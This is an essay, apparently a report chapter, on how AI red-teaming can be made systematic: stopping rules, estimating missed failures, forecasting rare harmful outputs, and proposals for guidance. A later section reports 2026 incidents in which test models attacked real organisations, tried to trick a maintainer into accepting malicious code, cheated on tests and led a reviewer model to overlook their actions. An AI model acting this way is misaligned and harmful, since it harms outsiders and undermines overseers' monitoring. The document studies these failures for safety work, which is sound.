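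A red team that stops when new findings become scarce should expect the same pattern. The remaining failures are ones its testers rarely trigger, but they may be just as harmful as those it found, and other people may trigger them more often.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. A chatbot isn't that slow, but its targets are usually less strict and its owner can test many copies at once. Twenty copies could run 300,000 conversations of five seconds each in less than a day.

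In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test setup is realistic and whether it detects failures reliably. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each of the 300,000 conversations would need 5,000 hours to check them. The chain could use another model to judge them, but would have to measure how often that model misses a wrong dose. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

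Daniels and Tudor make the more basic objection that a program doesn't have a constant probability of failure. They imagine software that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work perfectly for 35,040 hours, then fail on 29 February 2020. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, likewise doesn't let engineers derive a failure rate from the level of care taken in developing a program.

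Daniels and Tudor argue against a 2016 paper by Ladkin and Littlewood, who held that nobody knows when a program will receive an input that makes it fail, so engineers can model its failures as random. Littlewood and Strigini likewise consider probability the natural way to express uncertainty. This view suits language models better than it suits most software, because a model's answers vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same. But the objection still applies to everything around the model. The assistant could handle a million conversations correctly while the records are stable, then fail throughout the week when a manufacturer recalls a drug and doctors change thousands of prescriptions.

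Engineers can sometimes support a stronger claim than testing allows by adding a second, much simpler safeguard. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach describes a system with a complex part and a part simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose the complex part fails on one demand in 1,000, the simple part has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing any fault, and something defeats both parts together on one demand in 100,000. The chance of a dangerous failure is then about

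1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) = 1.1 in 100,000.

Justifying all three estimates made it unnecessary to run 300,000 tests of the complete system. The pharmacy's check of the live record could serve as the simple safeguard. But if a doctor records a cancellation under the wrong patient's name, neither the model nor the check will catch the mistake.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

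A red team that does find failures may want to know how many kinds it has missed. It can borrow the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught.

Suppose the pharmacy's specialists make the assistant fail 400 times. A reviewer sorts the 400 successful attacks into 60 kinds, of which 24 occurred once and 12 occurred twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is the share of successes whose kind occurred only once:

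24/400 = 6 per cent.

The reason is that a success removed at random stands in for the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 399 only if that kind was one of the 24 that occurred once. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this sort of problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers.

A formula that Anne Chao published in 1984 estimates the total number of kinds. It adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice, to the number of kinds already found:

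60 + 24²/(2 × 12) = 84.

The specialists have therefore probably missed at least 24 kinds. Chao's figure is a lower estimate, because a sample of 400 may miss hundreds of very rare kinds. The chain also can't tell from this figure whether the missing kinds are harmless or deadly.

The 6 per cent is an uncertain estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate. For 400 independent samples, the bound is about 26 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The error is usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold in the worst case, but a team would need more than 250,000 successes to reduce the bound to one percentage point.

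*Optimal discovery* uses the estimate to decide where to search next, which may suit red teams better than using it to decide when to stop. Suppose pharmacists achieved 100 of the 400 successes and jailbreak specialists, who attack different parts of the assistant, achieved the other 300. If 15 of the pharmacists' successes and 9 of the specialists' were the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 15 per cent for the pharmacists and 3 per cent for the specialists. The chain should give more of the remaining time to the pharmacists, unless they take at least five times as long as the specialists to achieve each success.

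*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing idea to the conditions a machine-learning system meets in use. It estimates how much of that use falls under conditions with too few examples in the data, or none. This would help the pharmacy because testing missed epilepsy tablets once is hardly better than not testing them at all.

### How red teams distort these estimates

Both estimates assume that each success is an independent draw from the same source, but human testers copy what works. Suppose the specialists shared the 24 kinds of attack that had succeeded only once, and the team repeated each of them successfully. The Good–Turing estimate would fall from 6 per cent to zero and Chao's from 84 kinds to 60, although nobody had discovered anything new. Paying a team a bonus for each new kind of attack would instead make the estimates too high, because its members would avoid repeating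 themselves and nearly every success would look unique.

How the reviewer defines a "kind" affects these estimates as much as the choice of denominator affects coverage. A stricter reviewer might separate failures by drug and sort the same 400 successes into 150 kinds, with 90 that occurred once and 30 that occurred twice. Good–Turing would then give 22.5 per cent and Chao's formula 285 kinds. A reviewer who used eight broad categories, each containing dozens of successes, would get zero per cent and eight kinds.

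The 6 per cent also refers to the next success by the same team working in the same way. It doesn't apply to patients, who aren't trying to break the assistant, or to a criminal with a method the specialists don't know. It stops applying once the chain fixes the 60 kinds or the supplier updates the model, because the next failures will come from a different system.

A red team can reduce some of these errors if its members work separately until the end, record repeated successes, and agree on how to sort them before seeing any results. A low estimate would then be reasonable grounds for ending that team's work and bringing in people with different skills.

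### Hours of effort and bounties

Security testers often care more about how much work a successful attack takes than about how many attacks fail. A team could promise to stop after the first break or after 800 hours of expert work, whichever comes first. A limit in hours is easier to relate to an attacker's resources than a limit in prompts, since an expert may think for a day before typing one. FAR.AI's leaderboard similarly measures what an attacker would have to spend.

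Suppose the ten specialists had spent all their 800 hours trying to read another patient's record, and failed. Littlewood and Strigini's formula then gives a similar expert about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in another 40 hours. If 100 such experts try for 40 hours each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. If that person posts the method online, the others can use it without spending 40 hours looking for one.

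The formula assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, which is rarely true of expert work. A team may use up its good ideas in the first week, so the second week adds hours but little evidence. A newcomer may then succeed within an hour by trying something the team never considered. The chain should therefore include who the experts were, what access they had and which approaches they tried, as well as the hours they spent.

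A bounty, a prize for anyone who breaks the system, brings in more people and can continue after launch. If nobody claims it, the strength of the evidence depends on how many capable people tried, which the organiser may not know. It also depends on the size of the prize. An expert who could earn $200 an hour elsewhere has no financial reason to spend more than 50 hours on a $10,000 prize if success is certain, or more than 10 hours if the chance of success is one in five. An unclaimed prize of this size is therefore poor evidence about attacks that take months. A thief who can sell patient records for more than $10,000 also won't report the flaw.

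### Forecasting rare failures

With all these methods, testers learn little from a test the assistant passes. Two groups of researchers have found ways to learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in a single test but has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability often shrank by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grew tenfold.

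Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in a million tries, or 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000, or 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of what it was. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then fail about 1.7 per cent of the time, although no prompt in the test failed more than once in 10,000 tries.

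Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a developer too confident. When Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest prompt across a wider range of test sizes, they underestimated its risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

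The forecasts have limits that matter to a red team. Jones and colleagues fitted each one to the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so a few unusual prompts can shift it. They tested forecasts only for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they started with. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which isn't true when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal.

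Measuring very small probabilities takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but 74 per cent of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

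To avoid sampling so many responses, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. In a simplified case, the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten, so each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, which add up to 0.05 failures in 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

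They also found that rewording a request could greatly change its risk. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For one of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 28 per cent. A team that tests one wording thousands of times may learn almost nothing about another. Estimating the risk of many wordings worked better. From the estimates for 30 per cent of their reworded requests, the researchers could predict the worst risks among the rest fairly accurately.

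The pharmacy couldn't use this method because it requires access to the model's internal workings, which only the supplier has. Both studies rely on automatic checks to decide which answers are harmful, and neither tested a complete product with records and an ordering system. Their methods are most useful to a model's developer, who can use them to check whether a clean result is likely to hold when millions of people use the model.

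### Choosing a rule for each claim

Whether a stopping rule is defensible depends on what its users want to claim afterwards. The pharmacy could defend the following rules, if it fixed them in advance and met the conditions above:

| Claim | When to stop | What would end the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers state a wrong dose | After 30,000 clean conversations sampled from real use | A new model, or a change in what patients ask |
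| The assistant hands over at least 99% of urgent cases | After 300 clean cases, varied as real ones are | A new model, or new handover rules |
| The former partner succeeds on fewer than 2% of evenings | After 150 failed evenings | A jailbreak that the testers didn't have |
| This team is unlikely to find many more kinds of failure | When Good–Turing falls below a level set beforehand, with testers working separately | A fix, a new model or a different team |
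| We looked for problems and fixed those we found | At any time, including a deadline | Nothing, because it describes past work |

A good system can fail a test that allows no failures. An assistant that fails on average once in 30,000 conversations has a third of the failure rate the first claim allows, but only a 37 per cent chance of passing. The chain could instead plan for 47,400 conversations and allow one failure, which supports the same claim. It must choose between the plans before testing. If it starts with the shorter plan and switches to the longer one after a failure, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has an 8 per cent chance of passing instead of 5.

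The hardest part of the first rule is getting realistic conversations before launch. The chain could run a trial in which a pharmacist checks each of the assistant's answers before it is sent. The questions would come from real patients, and the pharmacists could correct a wrong dose before anyone took it. At a minute each, checking 30,000 answers would take 500 hours of pharmacists' time.

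## The case for open-ended exploration

Every stopping rule the pharmacy could defend starts from a claim someone has already written down. Defenders of open-ended red-teaming object that an AI system's worst failures may be ones nobody has thought to write a claim about, so some testers must be free to look without a list. Much of their evidence comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products.

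### Harms that are on no list

People can only build benchmarks for harms they already know about. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that when models gain a new ability, they may cause harms that nobody fully understands yet and no benchmark covers. Microsoft's red team explores these unfamiliar situations, helps define the new kind of harm and builds tests for it, which other teams can then turn into benchmarks.

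Microsoft's testers tried using a jailbroken model as a telephone scammer because they suspected that the latest models were more persuasive than earlier chatbots. They combined the model with readily available speech software that let them control the tone of voice, so it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim without a human scammer. A benchmark that scored only the model's written answers wouldn't have revealed what the model and software could do together.

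Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a proof of concept and don't report how many people would fall for the scam. Telephone fraud is also an old crime, so a hazard analyst could have written "a criminal uses the model to defraud someone" without testing the model. But the analyst couldn't have known whether the model would comply, or whether it could sustain a phone conversation.

Feffer and colleagues provide broader support. They found that red-teamers in all six exercises caught harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. Those methods were mostly benchmarks and ratings of outputs, so this isn't evidence that red-teaming finds more than hazard analysis does. The order of the tests may also have helped the red teams. If developers had already fixed the problems that earlier evaluations found, the red-teamers would mostly have encountered the ones those evaluations had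 missed.

The researchers also describe a trade-off in how much to tell testers. Vague instructions avoid steering them toward problems the organisers already had in mind, but the testers may then spend their time on failures that hardly matter in real use. None of the six exercises combined a large group of ordinary people with open instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues think such a group might explore more widely, because its members wouldn't need quick successes. It would need experts to help judge the results. The disappointing coverage of crowdworkers paid by the task may therefore be due more to rushing than to exploration itself.

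### Behaviour that no design document describes

Systematic hazard analysis starts from a description of the system, which counts against using it on language models. A programmer can read the code of the pharmacy's ordering system to learn what it does with a cancelled prescription, but a language model's design doesn't reveal how it will answer a patient, as Khlaaf acknowledges.

Microsoft's Phi models show that training can have effects its designers didn't plan. The final stage of Phi-3.5's training, including its safety training, was only in English. When the red team also tested it in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, its refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well. A reviewer who had read only the training plan might have predicted the opposite. In the Phi-3 series, larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but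 may also make it easier to jailbreak.

The team tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, which is hard even to judge. Testers played roles including someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice and someone who intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the chatbots did, so the case only shows why such tests should be run. They argue that people have to do this work because judging how a reply might affect someone in distress takes emotional intelligence. Language models can reliably judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

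Suppose a patient tells the pharmacy's assistant that her husband died last week and asks for as many sleeping tablets as her prescription allows. The prescription is current, so the ordering system would accept the order, and the analysts' table of unsafe commands has no entry for it. A tester who plays the widow would find out whether the assistant notices anything wrong. An experienced pharmacist on the analysis team might have thought of this case too, but still wouldn't know how the model would respond.

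Microsoft's team is turning this exploration into a method by working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines. These set out the scenarios to test, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms by severity. A hazard analyst would ask for much the same things. Exploration came first here because the testers needed to see some conversations before they could write the guidelines.

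### Security work has no natural end

The defenders' remaining argument comes from computer security, where engineers assume that a determined attacker with enough resources will eventually get in. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research suggesting that, similarly, if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. The practical aim is therefore to make an attack require more resources than it is worth.

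Suppose a thief can sell a patient record for $20, and an expert would charge $5,000 to find a way past the assistant's safeguards. The attack is profitable only if the thief can take more than 250 records. If the thief could take 10,000 before anyone noticed, they would sell for $200,000, and the safeguards would have to make the attack 40 times as expensive to remove the profit. It would be easier to limit each account to one patient's record. The expert's price will also fall if somebody publishes a jailbreak or a cheaper model becomes able to find one, so adequate safeguards may become inadequate within months.

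Microsoft applied this reasoning to its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attacking them and fixing what failed. Because a fix can introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that it might be better for attackers and defenders to work together continuously. They expect prompt injection to become manageable in the same way as buffer overflows, a type of memory bug that was a major security problem in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated these bugs, but layers of defence now largely contain them.

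This is a convincing reason to keep testing after launch, but it doesn't justify testing without a plan. A team that never finishes testing can still decide before each round what it will attack and how expensive a successful attack should be. The argument also applies only to deliberate harm, which excludes the order for cancelled warfarin.

### Holding hazard analysis to the same standard

Critics fault red teams for having no measure of coverage and no rule for stopping, but hazard analysts have trouble with both too. Analysts studying cooperative driving stopped, as many red teams do, when nobody could think of anything more. Even with STPA's headings, nobody knows what share of the real hazards the list includes.

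Analysts could estimate that share by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 ways the pharmacy's assistant could cause harm, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the hazards there are, the total is

20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

The teams have listed 26 different hazards between them, so about four are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams learned from the same handbook and so overlook the same hazards. With 15 shared hazards, for example, the teams would have listed 23 different ones and the estimated total would fall to 24, so only one would seem to be missing. None of the hazard analyses of AI systems described earlier included such a check.

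Hazard analysts also can't yet say how often a model will fail, as Khlaaf concedes. The pharmacy's analysts might guess that the model states a wrong dose somewhere between once in 1,000 conversations and once in a million. At 50,000 conversations a day, that means anything from 50 wrong doses a day to one every 20 days. They could justify almost any rating of this hazard until somebody tests the model on realistic questions. Open-ended red-teamers can't supply the failure rate either, so its absence is a reason to do more statistical testing rather than more exploration.

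### Aircraft types and general-purpose agents

Khlaaf calls the risks of models with no stated limits on their use "intractable" to evaluate, and would have developers analyze each application separately, as regulators do with types of aircraft. This works well for the pharmacy's assistant, which has only two commands, so a table with STPA's four headings has eight cells. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can have far more. If it has a web browser and can write its own programs, its commands include anything that any website accepts. Analysts who listed 500 commands would have 2,000 cells to fill, and the agent might still use an unlisted command during its first task. Aircraft are easier to analyze this way because their controls stay the same throughout a flight and their pilots are trained and know the conditions the aircraft is approved for,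 while an agent's user may have no training and can ask for almost anything.

A developer can make the problem manageable again by restricting the agent. If ordinary software blocks the agent from every system except those on an approved list, analysts have a fixed set of commands to study. The restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful, since an agent limited to 20 approved websites can't look for a new supplier.

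Analysts can also study hazards that arise whatever the task, such as an agent acting on a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to it. They can require a safeguard outside the model to prevent this without knowing what the task is. But an agent that is free to work anywhere can cause many other harms that depend on the details of its task. The comparison with aircraft gives developers little help with these harms, and developers will have to learn about many of them by watching what agents do.

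### Models under test that reached real systems

Several cybersecurity tests of AI agents went wrong in 2026, although such tests should be among the easier uses of an agent to analyze, because the testers choose the task, the tools and the target. The testers wanted to measure hacking skill rather than red-team the models' safety, but the failures show what red-teaming and systematic hazard analysis might each have caught.

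In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An outside partner had built all four exercises. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the public versions.

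The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, detected an incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access, mainly so they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

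### What a hazard analysis would have raised

An analyst could have treated the test as a system like the pharmacy's, with the model as a controller that sends commands to other computers. One loss is harm to somebody outside the test, and the hazard is that the model can act on a system whose owner hasn't agreed to it. Routine questions about this hazard lead to most of the weaknesses that the two organisations later reported:

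| Weakness | Where | Question that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| No check caught the open internet connection | Anthropic | How do the testers know that the barrier is closed? |
| The testers allowed open internet access and didn't reconsider it soon enough as models improved | UK AISI | What stops the model from using the connection for anything else? |
| The instructions didn't say which outside systems or people were off limits | Both | How does the model learn the limits of its task? |
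| Nobody had monitoring in place that would stop such actions as they happened | Both | Who would find out, and how soon? |
| Errors in some instructions made the task seem impossible within its limits | UK AISI | What does the model do if it can't finish? |

Anthropic's open connection resembles the pharmacy's nightly copy because in both cases people relied on a belief about the state of the system and had no warning when it was wrong. An analyst could have found this problem without knowing anything about Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended, which strongly supports the safety engineers' position.

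The British case supports them less. UK AISI already knew the models had internet access, and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models. A hazard analysis would have helped only if somebody had repeated it when stronger models arrived, as OpenAI's analysts recommended for Codex. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

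### What only observation revealed

An analyst might also have identified the risk that a model would mistake a real company for part of the exercise. STPA analysts routinely look for controllers with a wrong picture of what they control, and the obvious remedy is to give the controller better information. When researchers at Anthropic and UK AISI tried this on Mythos 5, it often failed.

Anthropic first showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to its attack, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which it flagged the target as possibly real rose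 from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45 per cent.

Telling the model that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route in every trial, although in 22 per cent of trials it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding the model of the limits of its task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more steps since. An analyst could have required the testers to state the limits at the start of the exercise, but would have had no reason to expect the effect to fade so quickly.

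UK AISI researchers found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the researchers let it continue without asking, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

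A red team that only asks a model what it would do could get reassuring answers from a model that behaves badly when it is working. Open-ended exploration helps here only if the testers give the model real work and watch it for long enough. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Observation also revealed a problem with a safeguard, a language model that Anthropic uses to review other models' work afterwards and flag dangerous actions. The reviewer flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. An analyst might well have objected to relying on an account written by the system being checked, but removing that account would have made things worse in another of the incidents, where the reviewer detected the harm only because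 the model had mentioned it.

Anthropic couldn't have learned all this from its training records for the model. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment between them, and it chose the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, and still hasn't found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. This is good evidence for the defenders' argument that nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its design.

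The incident isn't good evidence for the exploration that developers were already doing. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. The behaviour harmed outsiders and was discovered by accident. Anthropic first said in July that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It revised this explanation only after systematic, controlled experiments in which researchers varied the evidence and compared the results.

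Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July behaviour was an isolated case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rate was only 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Such suspicions make planned tests as hard to interpret as open-ended ones.

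Preventing the incidents, however, did not require knowing how a model weighs evidence. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must keep models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Blocking the internet connection protects outsiders however the model behaves. Developers need the behavioural findings for agents that must work on the open internet, where the connection cannot be blocked.

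### The risk of hindsight

Writing the right question next to each weakness is easy once the weakness is known. An analyst at the start of 2026 would have had to pick out the open connection from many other possible failures and persuade a busy team to check it. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has reported that a hazard analysis raised these problems beforehand, so the table above is an argument about what the method could have found.

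There were some warnings. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a post from 21 July 2026 that reported cheating in all of the institute's tests of cyber capability. The institute detected its own incident a week later. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. These reports make it more plausible that an analyst would have asked what a model might do when it couldn't finish its task. But cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, and UK AISI says it didn't anticipate behaviour this severe.

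A fairer comparison would start with a test set-up that nobody has used. One group could do a hazard analysis of it while another spent the same number of hours exploring a sealed copy with the model running. The organisers would record both groups' predictions before the real tests began, then count how many of the problems that occurred each group had predicted. They should also count the predicted problems that did not occur, because a group that lists 200 possible failures is more likely to include the ones that happen than a group that lists 20, but gives the testers far more to check.

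## Proposals for making red-teaming systematic

Most critics want developers to keep red-teaming but to add something that ad hoc exercises lack, such as a record of the organisers' choices, a wider scope, or results that two teams can compare. Each proposal closes only some of the gaps, and most assume that a good list of hazards already exists.

### Questions for the organisers

Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 study of six exercises with a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after red-teaming. The pharmacy chain's two-week exercise, in which ten specialists found 40 problems, would do badly on it:

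| When | Main questions | The chain's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the system, with which safeguards? Which threat, and why that one? How much risk is acceptable? What counts as success, and could others repeat the work? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? | The current version; no stated threat, acceptable risk or measure of success; ten specialists |
| During | What time, computing power, access, tools and instructions do testers have? Do their resources match a real attacker's? | Two weeks and the chat window; no attacker to compare with |
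| After | Who sees the report? What did the exercise cost? Did it meet its criteria? Who makes each fix, and how will they check that it works? | A list of 40 problems, all fixed; no criteria to meet |

The most valuable questions are about the choice of target. Organisers have to explain how they identified a vulnerability, why they put it ahead of others and how much risk from it they would accept. But Feffer and colleagues don't give a method for working out the answers, so an organiser could just write "we brainstormed". The question bank also has no question about coverage, and its only question about stopping is whether the exercise has a time limit.

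People can fill in any list of questions for show. "Threat: malicious users. Acceptable risk: low" answers two of them without committing the chain to anything. A better answer is one that testing could disprove, such as that a patient's former partner will succeed on fewer than 2 per cent of evenings. Feffer and colleagues did not test whether the question bank leads to better exercises, and leave that to future research.

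Even so, writing the answers down is useful in practice because people mean different things by red-teaming. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, people at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulated attacks to find technical risks. Employees of technology companies described a more interpretive job, in which they judge a system's responses and consider human factors. A chain that hired an outside firm without a written brief might receive a list of jailbreaks when it expected an opinion on how the assistant treats anxious patients.

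### From inception to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues want to change what red teams examine and when they start. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI, and the people responsible state what they could never allow the system to do, which is similar to a hazard analyst's list of losses. At the design stage, the team asks how data could go wrong as it moves between components, so the pharmacy's team might find the nightly copy before anyone builds it.

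The later stages include hazards that testers of a running product would miss. If the chain switches off the assistant, the monthly orders it manages may stop, and patients could run out of their epilepsy drugs. The pharmacy's analysts had listed that hazard (H2) but had looked for its causes only in the working system.

Majumdar and colleagues call this macro-level red-teaming, and they call the usual probing of a model micro-level red-teaming. They want testers to choose what to try on the model based on knowledge of how people will use the system, and they want the team to reassess the whole system when testers find a flaw in the model.

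This proposal addresses the complaint that red-teamers arrive too late and look only at outputs. But it gives teams topics to discuss at each stage rather than a procedure for deriving hazards, and they can't tell when they have discussed enough. It also stretches the term "red-teaming" to include, at the maintenance stage, checking whether alarms work and whether the model's accuracy is slipping, which most companies would call operations. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs tools that haven't been built yet and changes in how organisations work, and that security methods may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is partly random.

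### Specifications for products and attackers

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Scale, proposes that testers work from a written safety specification for each product. It argues that there is no useful shared definition of harmful behaviour, because an answer that is dangerous from a medical adviser may be fine in a writing tool. A pharmacy chain, for example, could specify that its assistant gives doses only for medicines in the patient's record and refers every urgent symptom to a pharmacist. A tester could then mark most replies as a pass or a failure without debating what harm means.

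Scale's researchers also want tests to include the product's surroundings. They say testers should examine the tools the model can use and follow whole conversations instead of single replies. Testers should also attack the monitoring by trying to finish a forbidden task without setting off an alarm.

A specification can be wrong, however. If the chain had specified that the assistant must order only drugs listed in its copy of the medication records, the order for cancelled warfarin would have passed every test. The analysts' requirement that the ordering system must check the live record is also a product specification, but it is better because it came from a search for ways the system could hurt patients.

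The roadmap also criticises red-teamers for spending too much effort on abstract social bias and too little on concrete harms such as fraud and leaked data. The two can overlap. For example, if the assistant misreads questions from patients who write imperfect English, those patients will get worse advice about their doses.

Other proposals specify the attacker. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) asked NIST to define the types of AI red-teaming, treat threat modelling as essential, and recommend realistic simulations of persistent, well-resourced attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests writing test requirements for named levels of attacker, from OC3 (persistent non-state groups) to OC5 (states with very large resources).

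A team that simulates OC5 would start with an insider's password, access to the buildings and full knowledge of the system. This lets a short exercise represent an attacker who could spend months obtaining those things. The same method applies to the patient's former partner, who is far below OC3, and the chain's threat model already specifies the former partner's resources.

### Results that others can compare

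CSET (2025) concentrates on measurement and suggests that a red team testing a model's safeguards should also attack a version without them. Suppose 10 out of 100 attacks succeed against the pharmacy's assistant. If 40 of the same attacks succeed with the safeguards off, the safeguards stop three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise work. If only 12 succeed, they stop just a sixth.

It also suggests measuring how much testers had to change a prompt to get past the safeguards. One measure could be edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. The edit distance between "dose" and "doze" is one. If testers needed three edits to beat last year's assistant and 30 to beat this year's, the safeguards have probably improved. But a large edit distance doesn't always mean hard work, since a free translation program can change nearly every character in a second.

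CSET also suggests that organisers restrict what a model may do instead of listing everything it may not do, which leaves less to test. The pharmacy has done this by giving its assistant only two commands. A trial release to a small group of users would also help, because red-teamers could learn how people really use the product.

Outsiders can compare results only if developers publish more about their tests. Participants in CSET's workshop wanted such disclosure, and CSET would like a body such as NIST to collect and publish good practices. CSET is less sure how to get companies to take part. Making them liable for the harm their models cause would give them more reason to test thoroughly, but that harm is difficult to quantify, and a liable company might still keep its tests secret.

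### Official guidance and its status

Official bodies have begun to write guidance on making red-teaming systematic, but it is voluntary, and the international specification for red-teaming is unfinished. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose binding duties.

The international standards bodies have made more progress on testing in general than on red-teaming. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, published in November 2025, is the second part of a series on testing AI. It applies existing software-testing standards to AI, and testers who follow it choose their methods according to the system's risks. The seventh part will cover red-teaming, including how to identify risks, plan an exercise, report the findings and fit the work into a system's life cycle. ISO/IEC registered this project in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards institute, lists it as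 a project rather than a finished document. An eighth part, on systems that generate text, is meant to build on the seventh and exists only as a draft.

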